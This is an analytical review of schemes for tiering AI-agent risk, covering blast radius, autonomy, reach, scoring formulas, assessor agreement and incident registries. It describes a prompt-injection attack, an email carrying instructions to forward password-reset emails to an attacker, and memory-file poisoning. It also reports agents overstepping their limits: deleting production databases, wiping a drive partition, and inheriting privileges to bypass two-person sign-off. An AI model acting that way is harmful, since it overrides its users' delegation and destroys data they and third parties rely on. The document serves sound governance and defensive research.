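OpenAI offers three measures of blast radius. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before anyone or anything else has to approve the next step. This last measure is probably the easiest to estimate, because an assessor can follow the agent's permissions up to the next required approval. The overnight coding agent needs no approval, so its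 maximum completed effect includes the loss of the whole production database.

An agent can cause a large total loss even when each action is limited. For example, an agent may be allowed to pay invoices of up to $500 without approval, with no limit on the number of payments. If it makes 200 wrong payments of $500 overnight, the company loses $100,000. Defining blast radius by one wrong action leaves out this total. *AI-GRACE* accounts for it better, because its authorisation decision covers the sequence of actions and the aggregate exposure.

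Stein estimates stakes with less work by finding the occupation that a tool supports and looking up how consequential decisions in that occupation are, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works for tracking thousands of public tools but is too crude for a single deployment, since a file editor gets the same rating whether it edits a scratch file or payroll records.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats reversibility as a property of the action. Reversibility depends on how the tool works and what it takes to undo the action in practice. A manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover. The paper contrasts a pending case note, which a caseworker can still amend, with a submitted filing, which requires a formal cancellation or appeal to withdraw. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because of what it triggers, such as a sale.

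The most reliable way to check whether a system can be recovered is to restore a copy from its backups and time it. When Claude Opus 5 destroyed a company's production database, the backups saved only part of the data. Backups can't undo the disclosure of information. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply limits one way that information could get out, but the agent has still read the cases, and the information could get out in other ways.

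### Crossing autonomy with reach

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, Huang (2025) objects that AWS's scopes combine two separate properties, whether an agent can change data and how independently it works. A fraud-detection agent that monitors payments around the clock but can't block one is read-only, as in Scope 1, and self-starting, as in Scope 4. Huang also thinks "No Agency" is a misleading name for Scope 1, because a read-only agent still chooses which sources to query and how to combine the results, and can expose sensitive data in doing so.

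Huang's alternative is a three-by-three grid. One side records whether the agent can read, write or do both, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The other records low, medium or high independence, also worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The risk score is the product:

- The fraud agent scores 3 (read-only, high independence). Its controls include a limit of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session opens more than 50,000 customer records.
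- An agent that manages server settings scores 4 (write-only, medium independence). It changes test systems alone but needs approval for production.
- An agent that responds to cyberattacks by itself scores 9 (read and write, high independence), because waiting for approval could give attackers time to finish.

The scores don't always agree with Huang's reasoning. Huang considers the fraud agent inherently less risky than an agent that can write but needs approval for every change, since people may approve a malicious change. But the fraud agent scores 3 and the other agent scores 2, so the fraud agent gets the stricter requirements. The write-only category is also doubtful, because the server-settings agent detects when settings have drifted, which it could hardly do without reading them.

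*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* combines Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels with five levels of "agency", a concept close to reach. At agency L1, the agent only reasons over supplied text. At L2 it has safe internal tools, such as a code sandbox, and at L3 it can read outside sources but not change them. At L4 it can also make changes that are easy to undo, and at L5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

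The paper accepts Feng and colleagues' view that a designer can set an agent's autonomy and reach separately, but argues that they constrain each other in practice. When an agent works more independently, people have fewer chances to correct it, so it should be able to do less. The paper considers two lopsided designs workable: a powerful agent that acts only on command, and a read-only agent that monitors new legislation by itself and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. An agent that carries out a whole procurement without sign-off offers the most value but faces the highest barriers. The paper draws curves through equally viable combinations, but these are sketches that aren't based on measurements.

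The coding agent is a useful test of the three schemes. Suppose the gate in configuration B covers every change but not reading or planning.

| Configuration | AWS scope | Huang's score | Autonomy and agency levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sandbox | 3 | 9 | autonomy L5, agency L2 |
| B: staging | 2 | 6 | autonomy L4, agency L4 |
| C: overnight | 4 | 9 | autonomy L5, agency L5 |

AWS ranks the sandbox above the staging server, and Huang gives the sandbox the same score as the production run. Both schemes record that the agent can change something but not what it can change. Huang does tell organisations to consider how critical the affected systems are, but this is not part of the score. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* also has a list of agent types, but all three configurations would fall under "coding assistants", so only its scoring could distinguish them.

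The autonomy-and-agency grid describes reach much better because its second scale includes how isolated the agent is and how hard its changes are to undo. But the grid doesn't measure how much an agent can change, so an agent that can submit one filing and an agent that can overwrite a million customer records are both at agency L5.

### What *ASTELD*'s test shows

*ASTELD* classifies platforms on six axes: architecture, security posture, tool integration, execution, level of autonomy and deployment. Security runs from S1, with no built-in boundary, to S4, with enterprise features such as role-based permissions, single sign-on and audit logs. Autonomy runs from L1, where every action needs an instruction, to L5, where the agent runs continuously without oversight. Each platform gets its most typical category on each axis, or a range when common setups differ. OpenClaw gets L2/L4 for autonomy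 because it is designed to require approval for each action, but many users turn that off.

The paper applied the axes to eight platforms, and each got a different profile. This is a weak test, because the six axes allow 6,400 combinations and platforms would have to be very similar to share one. Architecture and tool integration alone distinguish all eight, so the result did not depend on the autonomy and deployment axes. The paper had also screened its candidate axes for whether they separated at least two systems.

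The second test used more than 50 projects derived from OpenClaw. *ASTELD* reports that these mostly changed security, execution and deployment, the areas it describes as most constrained in OpenClaw. The 11 projects in its published table only partly fit this pattern. Three have a new security category, two a new execution category and one a new deployment category, but three have a new architecture category.

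*ASTELD*'s most quoted finding is likely to be that none of the eight platforms combines local deployment (D1) with enterprise-grade security (S4). But OpenClaw is the only D1 platform of the eight, so this gap means only that OpenClaw isn't S4. Tencent's adaptation of OpenClaw did reach S4, but it moved to a server. The definition of S4 may partly explain this, because it includes single sign-on and central audit logs, which organisations want on shared systems. The gap may not last, since the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* mentions newer variants, including Nvidia's NemoClaw, though it tells organisations to verify whether these meet their security requirements.

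These results show that the axes can describe differences between designs, but not that the axes predict harm. *ASTELD* says it does not claim the relationships are causal. A test of prediction would compare how often platforms with different profiles cause harm, adjusting for how much people use them. OpenClaw's profile plausibly explains its weaknesses, but it is only one platform, and its weaknesses were already known.

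*ASTELD* classifies platforms, but an organisation has to oversee deployments. OpenClaw can therefore have the same profile whether it uses a person's main login or an empty account on a dedicated virtual machine.

### Private data, untrusted content and outward communication

Listing the dimensions separately can miss risks that come from combining them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to it, reads content the attacker could have written, and can send information out.

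The attack works because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the material it reads. Willison's example is an email assistant that receives a message asking it to forward the user's password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them. The attacker's instruction arrives in the message, the secrets are in the inbox, and the assistant can send them out by email.

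Removing any one property prevents this attack, because the attacker needs untrusted content to instruct the agent, private data to steal, and outward communication to get the data out. The same permission can therefore be fairly harmless for one agent and dangerous for another. If the overnight coding agent can already read customer data and call outside services, letting it read bug reports from the public gives it all three properties, although reading bug reports sounds like the least risky thing it does. A score that gave one point per property would rise only from 2 to 3, even though the attack has become possible.

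Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for oversight. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session unless it is supervised, such as through human approval. Meta broadens outward communication to include changing the state of a system, so the rule also covers attacks intended to destroy something. An email agent could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, working in a test environment without sensitive data, or sending messages to new recipients only after a person has checked them.

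The rule is easy to apply and accounts for an interaction that separate scales miss, but Meta says that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent with production access and no untrusted input complies with the rule and can still delete the database.

The other difficulty is memory that lasts between sessions. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context, so the model starts without the earlier text. But OpenClaw stores instructions and knowledge in files that it loads at startup. An attacker who gets a sentence into those files in one session can influence the next, even if the agent reads nothing untrusted during that later session. An assessor should therefore include earlier sessions when assessing an agent with lasting memory. Tang and Saadé include memory persistence among the behaviours they want evaluators to score, and it probably belongs alongside the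 other dimensions of reach.

The combination also complicates the case for read-only agents. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image, so an agent at agency L3 that reads private files and browses the web can have all three properties. The legislation monitor is a good candidate for high autonomy because its sources are public and its briefings stay on an internal dashboard.

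### The schemes side by side

A dash in the table means that the scheme's categories don't record the dimension, even if its accompanying advice mentions it. IMDA and OpenAI cover the most dimensions, but they provide factors and questions for an assessor, whereas AWS, Huang and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* provide classes.

| Scheme | Initiation mode | Deployment locus | Connectivity | Privileges | Blast radius | Reversibility |
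| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | person or self-starting | – | – | read-only or able to change | – | – |
| Huang | – | – | – | read, write or both | – | – |
| *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* | – | – | none, internal or external | read or write | – | cheap or costly to undo |
| *ASTELD* | partly, through event-driven execution | device, own server, vendor's cloud or inside an application | how the agent finds its tools | – | – | – |
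| IMDA | – | partly, through who operates the agent | sandbox, internal or external | read or write, and access to sensitive data | tolerance for error and number of critical processes | ease of reversing changes |
| OpenAI | – | local, remote or hybrid | data, systems and destinations | actions the agent can cause | harm possible despite controls | irreversible or costly outcomes |
| Stein | – | – | constrained or unconstrained environment | perception, reasoning or action | stakes of the occupation | – |
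| Meta | – | – | untrusted input and outward communication | private data and changing state | – | – |

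## How are the dimensions combined into a tier, and do the tiers sort agents usefully?

After scoring an agent on several dimensions, an organisation needs a rule for combining the scores into one tier. The choice of rule matters because many agents are risky in some respects and harmless in others. A tool that advises doctors, for example, may hold very sensitive records but be unable to change anything. Some rules would put it in the strictest tier and others near the bottom.

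### Twelve scores and the worst of them

Hannah Liu and two colleagues published the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* in July 2026. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions and separately picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The agent is high risk if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low risk if every score is 1. An agent on the border between low and medium is classed as medium if its autonomy level is L3 or L4. A system of several agents gets the highest tier of any agent in it.

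Each tier has its own controls. For low-risk agents they include documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk agents get limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. High-risk agents are subject to third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and the board may have to approve them before deployment.

The table gives one reasonable scoring of the coding agent's three configurations, on the assumption that the agent keeps a record only within each session and that the source code is confidential.

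| Dimension | Scores 1 if | Scores 3 if | A: sandbox | B: staging | C: overnight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | a person approves every action | nobody oversees it in real time | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | decisions concern one task | decisions affect the whole enterprise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | actions are independent | it runs in continuous feedback loops | 2 | 2 | 2 |
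| Action authority | it only reads or advises | it has full authority to execute transactions | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | it reaches one internal system | it reaches third-party systems | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blast radius | one user | the whole enterprise or the public | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | no memory | long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | fully reversible | irreversible or cascading | 1 | 1 | 3 |
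| Control authority | it works alone | it directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | public data | regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | no aggregation | information builds up across sessions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | constrained outputs | external paths | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average score | | | 1.42 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Autonomy level | | | L5 | L4 | L5 |
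| Tier | | | high | medium | high |

ARC puts the sandbox in the same tier as the overnight run, above the staging server. The sandbox has no scores of 3, but its developer can only watch and stop the agent, which makes the agent L5. Without the L5 rule, it would be medium risk, like the staging server. The rule would therefore assign third-party validators to an agent that can do little harm beyond wasting one developer's afternoon.

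The low tier is very hard to reach. An agent that carries out a series of actions needs a record of what it has done, and memory within a session scores 2 on persistence. Of the seven example agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are high risk, three are medium and none are low. One of the medium ones is an autocomplete tool that only suggests code. ARC's separate list of coding-assistant types gives low risk as the expected tier for such tools, but the example scores 2 for session memory and 2 for confidential source code.

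### The average has no effect

Averaging can't help separate the medium and low tiers under the published rules, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. An agent can average 1.5 only if some dimension scores above 1, in which case its highest score already makes it medium or high risk. The adjustment for L3 and L4 is probably redundant too, because an agent at those levels takes some actions without approval and should score at least 2 on autonomy.

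An agent's average score does not determine its tier. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages 1.17 and is high risk, while an agent with twelve 2s averages 2.0 and is medium risk. ARC's example knowledge assistant, with ten 1s and two 2s, also averages 1.17 but is medium risk. The average could still help rank agents within a tier, but the framework does not use it for that.

There is a good case for setting the tier by the worst score, because harmless properties often do nothing to reduce a dangerous one. An agent's lack of long-term memory does not help anyone recover a deleted database, so it shouldn't offset a 3 for reversibility. Liu and colleagues give the example of a decision support system that averages only 1.42 but handles regulated data, the property that most needs attention and that averaging would hide.

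They also consider the objection that the rule is too restrictive and could discourage useful products, such as the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They reply that flagging a severe risk early lets developers build safeguards that help a product last. That reasonably answers the concern about innovation, but it doesn't address what happens when most agents are in the top tier.

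Taking the worst score also misses risks that come from combinations of properties. The attack Willison describes requires an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. None of ARC's twelve dimensions covers whether the agent reads untrusted content. Even if one did, an agent could score 2 on all three properties and be rated medium risk, although an attacker would have everything needed to steal its data.

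### How many agents end up at the top?

Suppose an agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any of twelve dimensions, and each dimension has an independent 10% chance of scoring 3. The chance of avoiding a 3 on all twelve is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28%, so 72% of agents would be high risk. The figure would be 47% with six dimensions and 88% with twenty. Under this kind of rule, adding a dimension can raise an agent's tier but never lower it, so a more thorough questionnaire puts more agents in the top tier.

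Real scores are correlated, which makes the top tier smaller. An agent with production credentials is likely to score 3 on blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity together. If the same 10% of agents scored 3 on every dimension, only 10% would be high risk. ARC's seven examples show some of this clustering. Of their 84 scores, 11 (13%) are 3s. If scores were independent at that rate, 81% of agents would be in the top tier, but only four of the seven (57%) are. The examples are hypothetical, so they are weak evidence about the share of top-tier agents in a real company.

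The size of the top tier determines how much attention each agent in it can get. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 agents and 1,000 hours a year for reviewing them.

| Who gets reviewed | Agents | Hours each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| every agent | 1,000 | 1 |
| only the high tier, if scores are independent | 718 | 1.4 |
| only a high tier of 100 | 100 | 10 |

With 718 of the 1,000 agents in the high tier, reviewing only that tier gives each of them about 24 more minutes of review and leaves the other 282 with none. That is too little benefit to justify the work of scoring every agent on twelve dimensions.

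A small top tier can leave out dangerous agents. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents account for nearly all the expected harm. If the tier of 718 includes all 50, they get about 70 hours of review between them. If the tier of 100 includes only 40, those 40 get 400 hours and the other ten get none. Which is better depends on what a review has to find. An hour and a half may be enough to notice that an agent has production credentials it doesn't need, but not to test whether the backups work. An organisation could therefore apply low-effort controls, such as logging and a kill switch, to every agent with a 3 and use a ranking to decide how to allocate reviewers' time.

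### A weighted formula

*Recursive Governance*, which also appeared in July 2026, calculates a single "materiality" score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is tool complexity, which is capped at 20. Each tool adds 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The highest possible score is 38. An agent enters the middle tier at 15.2 (40% of the maximum) and the top tier at 28.5 (75%).

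The cap on tools helps keep a large number of tools from inflating an agent's score. One of the paper's example agents, which indexes documents and logs with 60 read-only tools, has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the formula added the tool points directly to I × A, the agent would score 32 and rank near the top. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in the bottom tier.

The paper proves that tools can add at most 8 points to an agent's score, which is not enough to reach the middle tier from zero. It also claims to prove that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier, but an agent that already has some points can cross a cut-off by gaining tools. For example, an agent with an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and no tools scores 12, which is in the bottom tier. Forty read-only internal tools would raise its score to 20, well into the middle tier.

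To score the coding agent, we assume it has a file editor and a test runner in every configuration. In configuration B, it can also change a staging database. In configuration C, it can irreversibly change the production database and read from an outside service.

| Configuration | Impact (I) | Autonomy (A) | Tools (T) | Score (R) | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sandbox | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | bottom |
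| B: staging | 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 5.4 | bottom |
| C: overnight | 10 | 3 | 11 | 22.4 | middle |

This order is much better than ARC's, and it separates the overnight run from the other two. But the overnight run isn't in the top tier, even with the highest possible impact. People read its logs every morning, which the autonomy scale counts as level 3, although a morning review would not stop the agent from deleting the database at night. An agent at level 3 can score at most 26, which is too low for the top tier.

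The formula also greatly lowers an agent's score if its actions need approval. An agent that needs approval for every action can score at most 14, which puts it in the bottom tier regardless of its impact and tools. This makes sense only if the approver reliably catches dangerous actions.

*Recursive Governance* applies the formula to 17 invented agents and places four in the top tier, six in the middle and seven at the bottom. It then uses a simulation to examine how one agent's failure affects the agents that depend on it, and whether a monitor detects changes in their reasoning. It doesn't test whether agents with higher scores do more harm.

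### Maximum, average and product on the same agents

Other schemes use simpler arithmetic. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) takes a weighted average of autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how easily the agent's policy can change, each scored from 1 to 3, and sets a threshold of 2.5. With equal weights, an agent that scored 3 on reversibility and blast radius but 1 on the other two would average 2.0, below the threshold.

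The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) scores a system's criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact radius. The organisation's earlier announcement of the method, *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), multiplies the four scores to get an overall score. A low-risk content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 48.

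The next table applies all three rules to the same five agents, using the Alliance's four factors and illustrative scores from 1 to 3.

| Agent | Criticality | Autonomy | Permissions | Impact | Maximum | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sandbox | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| B: staging | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 8 |
| C: overnight | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
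| Advisory tool for doctors | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 6 |
| Payments agent with approval for every action | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 27 |

All three rules rank the overnight run highest, alone or tied, but they place the advisory tool differently. The maximum ranks it level with the overnight run, the average ranks it level with the staging server, and the product ranks it below the staging server. Under the product rule, a gate that reduces the payments agent's autonomy from 3 to 1 cuts its score by two-thirds. The Cloud Security Alliance presents this as an advantage, because small improvements to guardrails or permissions can lower the score substantially, but a gate that doesn't work lowers the score without reducing the risk.

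Multiplying the scores resembles the expected-harm formula, but that formula multiplies real quantities, while these scores only rank agents. In the earlier example, the average loss from a wrong action was $2 in the sandbox and $5,000 overnight, a 2,500-fold difference that a scale from 1 to 3 can show as at most threefold. If each point stood for a tenfold increase, the right method would be to add the scores, because they would be exponents, and adding exponents multiplies the quantities they represent.

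OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns that averaging ordinal scores (scores that show order but not distance) across findings produces a meaningless number. Its own method for scoring security flaws in agents starts with the flaw's standard severity out of 10 and adds an uplift for ten characteristics, such as autonomy, tools and memory. In one example, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, and the uplift raises the severity from 8.7 to 9.7. Harmless characteristics therefore can't lower a severe flaw's score, though proven safeguards can reduce the total by up to a third. The uplift is still a sum of ten ordinal ratings, so OWASP's warning partly applies to its own method.

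Cut-offs matter as much as the formula. *AURA* (2025) scores actions from 0 to 100, with automatic approval up to 30 and escalation to a person from 60. An action that scores 29 is approved automatically while one that scores 31 gets extra safeguards, even though the two are practically the same.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, scored 13 real open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, using two formulas with different weights. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings), but the formulas assigned the same risk tier, out of five, to only 46% of the agents. The main formula rated one agent "High" and none "Critical", whereas a simple threshold on autonomy and tool risk flagged seven of the 13. Dutta and Moharir conclude that the score suits triage but not automated certification. The sample is small, but the result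 suggests that an organisation can trust the ranking more than the tier.

### Do assessors agree on the scores?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may interpret ARC's rubric differently, but they don't report testing how often this happens. One of their seven example agents is a transaction agent, which they define as able to execute financial or commercial actions. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3 on the rubric's action authority scale, but they score this agent 1. A score of 3 would move it from medium to high risk, and five of the seven examples would then be in the top tier.

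The closest test comes from *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating how mature agents are. In 22 pairs of repeat ratings, the two ratings used different panels of judges and different dossiers of evidence. Where both panels rated a capability, 84% of the ratings matched exactly and almost all the others were one step apart, but the overall level matched in only 11 of the 22 pairs. In another eight pairs, only the panel changed and the overall level always matched, so much of the disagreement probably came from the evidence. More than half of the differing ratings (116 of 219) involved a capability that one panel rated and the other left unassessed.

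Small disagreements could matter a lot under ARC. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each of the twelve dimensions. The assessor would then rate the agent high risk 46% of the time.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. A one-level difference barely changes an average, but the difference between a 2 and a 3 decides an ARC tier. Most of their disagreements were over controls that were described in documents but that the assessors had no inspectable evidence were in force.

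People agree less when they have to judge how much independence is appropriate. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged whether an agent should act at once in each of 156 scenarios, and their alpha was 0.54. It fell to 0.44 when they chose among four responses. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts rated the feasible level of human involvement in work tasks. Their alpha was 0.51, even though the researchers had arranged extra reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together.

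By contrast, *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports very high agreement (0.94 on Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic) between researchers who used a five-level scale to classify how much autonomy developers would accept. But they were classifying what developers had written, which is easier than judging what an agent might do. This suggests that assessors would agree more if they had to look up facts, such as whether a credential permits deletion, than if they had to judge "the scale of potential harm".

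Practitioners can also find classification difficult. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) reports a study in which 78 employees of a large company used an online tool to classify their own AI systems under the EU AI Act. In a follow-up to the first trial, only half of the respondents felt confident using the tool without help. In the second trial, 21 of 67 users had difficulty with particular questions. The study did not measure whether two people classifying the same system would choose the same tier.

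### Do the scores predict incidents?

Neither ARC nor *Recursive Governance* offers evidence that agents with higher scores cause more harm. Existing incident records can't supply it either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public events, but nobody can calculate how often each kind of agent fails without knowing how many of each are in use.

A proper test would score a large set of deployments in advance, follow them for a year or more, and compare the harm per action in each tier. If high-tier agents get better controls and the controls work, though, those agents may cause no more harm than low-tier ones, and a successful scheme would appear unable to predict harm. Researchers could partly correct for this by also counting the wrong actions that gates and reviewers stopped.

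## Which dimensions go with harm in recorded incidents?

Nobody has followed scored deployments for a year to see which ones cause harm, so the best substitute is the public record of past incidents. Several researchers have coded these incidents by how independently the AI system was acting. They have to separate harm that actually occurred from harm that was only shown to be possible, because security researchers publish many attacks that never hurt anyone.

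### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took the action itself. The others include cases where a person acted on the system's output and cases where the system was an autonomous machine without generative AI. Someone suffered harm in 81 of the 336 (24%).

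Each record's autonomy label reflects the most independent action in the event, regardless of how the product was marketed. An assistant acts within an exchange the user started. An approval-gated agent needs explicit confirmation for a consequential step. A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps within a delegated task, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a production database. A fully autonomous agent acts with no person checking at the time.

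The share of records with realized harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for approval-gated agents, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These are shares of published records, not of agents or actions, and they depend heavily on how each event became public. They therefore do not show that removing an approval gate makes an agent almost seven times as dangerous.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
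| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real attack or attempted attack | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw or threat reported through responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

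Each cell gives the number of records with realized harm out of the total. Real attacks and failures usually involved harm, but disclosures and demonstrations almost never did. Real attacks and failures make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated agents, 31% for semi-autonomous agents and 56% for fully autonomous agents. These percentages are close to the share of records with harm in each group, so most of the apparent effect of autonomy comes from the mix of record types.

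The share of records with realized harm depends partly on who publishes them. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated what share of records would involve harm if every autonomy group had the same mix of disclosure routes as the full catalogue of 487. The shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents. All but the last are higher than before, because real attacks and failures are more common in the full catalogue. Repeating the calculation with only the 336 records in the table gives 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. The steep rise in harm with autonomy disappears in both calculations, although the figures for approval-gated agents depend on very few real events.

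The registry is compatible with autonomy having a large effect on harm or none. How an event becomes public depends partly on the harm, since a company that loses its database has a failure to report. If autonomy did cause more failures in the field, the registry would contain more field failures by autonomous agents, as it does, and adjusting for how events became public would remove much of the real effect. The registry also rarely includes cases where a gate prevented harm.

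All five authors work for Anaconda, which sells agent-security products, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. They argue against reading the most alarming figure as an effect of autonomy, although a security vendor might be expected to promote it. The labels are a larger concern, because one curator made or settled them and a second reviewer could see the original labels while checking them. Nobody knows how often two people working independently would agree.

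The same table offers some evidence about connectivity. Of the 81 harmful records, 44 were real attacks and 34 were failures with no attacker (the other three began as disclosures or demonstrations). A scheme based only on exposure to attackers, like Meta's Rule of Two, would therefore not address about 42% of the recorded harms.

### What changes when the agent acts alone

Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied how failures differ rather than how often they happen. They drew 695 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They classed an incident as low-autonomy if a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and as high-autonomy if the system led and the person only delegated, approved or observed. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on this division (kappa = 0.95).

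There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. The team sorted the failures into twelve modes and found all twelve in both groups. An incident could have more than one mode. The table lists seven of the modes and the percentage of each group's incidents that involved each one.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent exceeds what the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
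| Nobody has time to intervene | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Authority granted for one purpose extends to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Nobody can repair the damage effectively | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Nobody notices the error before it has consequences | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Users can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Users become unhealthily dependent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

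These percentages describe failures that occurred, so calculating them doesn't require a count of agents in use. They do depend on which failures journalists report, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in size. The contrast in time to intervene is still striking, and it is consistent with the middle factor of the expected-harm formula, the chance that nobody stops a wrong action. But part of the contrast follows from the definitions, because the high-autonomy group is made up of systems that act between points of human involvement.

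The change is easier to understand from the paired cases than from the counts. When Microsoft Copilot falsely portrayed a German journalist as a criminal, the company could correct the output, although the correction lasted only three days. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, the agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The failure mode is the same in both cases, but the agent had deleted the files needed to repair the damage.

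Failures can also reach people who never used the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. Lovable, a tool that builds websites, generated a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

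Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. Their finding that all twelve failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy isn't enough to establish this. Broad categories, such as exceeding what the user delegated, will appear almost anywhere, and a mode can occur at both levels while being a hundred times rarer at one of them. The team also developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, which they acknowledge made new high-autonomy categories less likely to emerge.

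The comparison between low- and high-autonomy systems has other limits. The low-autonomy group includes chatbots and voice assistants such as Replika and Alexa, so part of the contrast is between systems that converse and systems that act. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones come from the later years, when systems were more capable, so capability may also explain part of the contrast. Agents that need a person to approve their proposals count as high autonomy, so the study can't isolate the effect of requiring approval.

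In *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), two language models coded 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, and Perez settled the hard ones. The system was stopped in 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23% with tools that assisted a person's decision, and 32% with agentic systems. A stop in this study is usually a company withdrawing a product, or a regulator or court intervening, and it can come long after the first wrong action. The higher rate for agentic systems therefore doesn't mean that people caught more wrong actions in time.

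The agentic group is also small, with 120 incidents, and unlike the agents that most tiering schemes cover. Physical harm occurred in 81 of the incidents, and Perez rates the autonomy labels among the least reliable in the dataset. In 35 agentic incidents, the system could in principle have been stopped, but nobody had the means or the authority to stop it. The missing element was technical in 30 of those 35, and only six of the 30 involved software agents.

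### Inherited privileges and the Kiro outage

The evidence that an agent's privileges go with harm comes mostly from individual incidents with a clear mechanism. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that AWS normally requires for production changes. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

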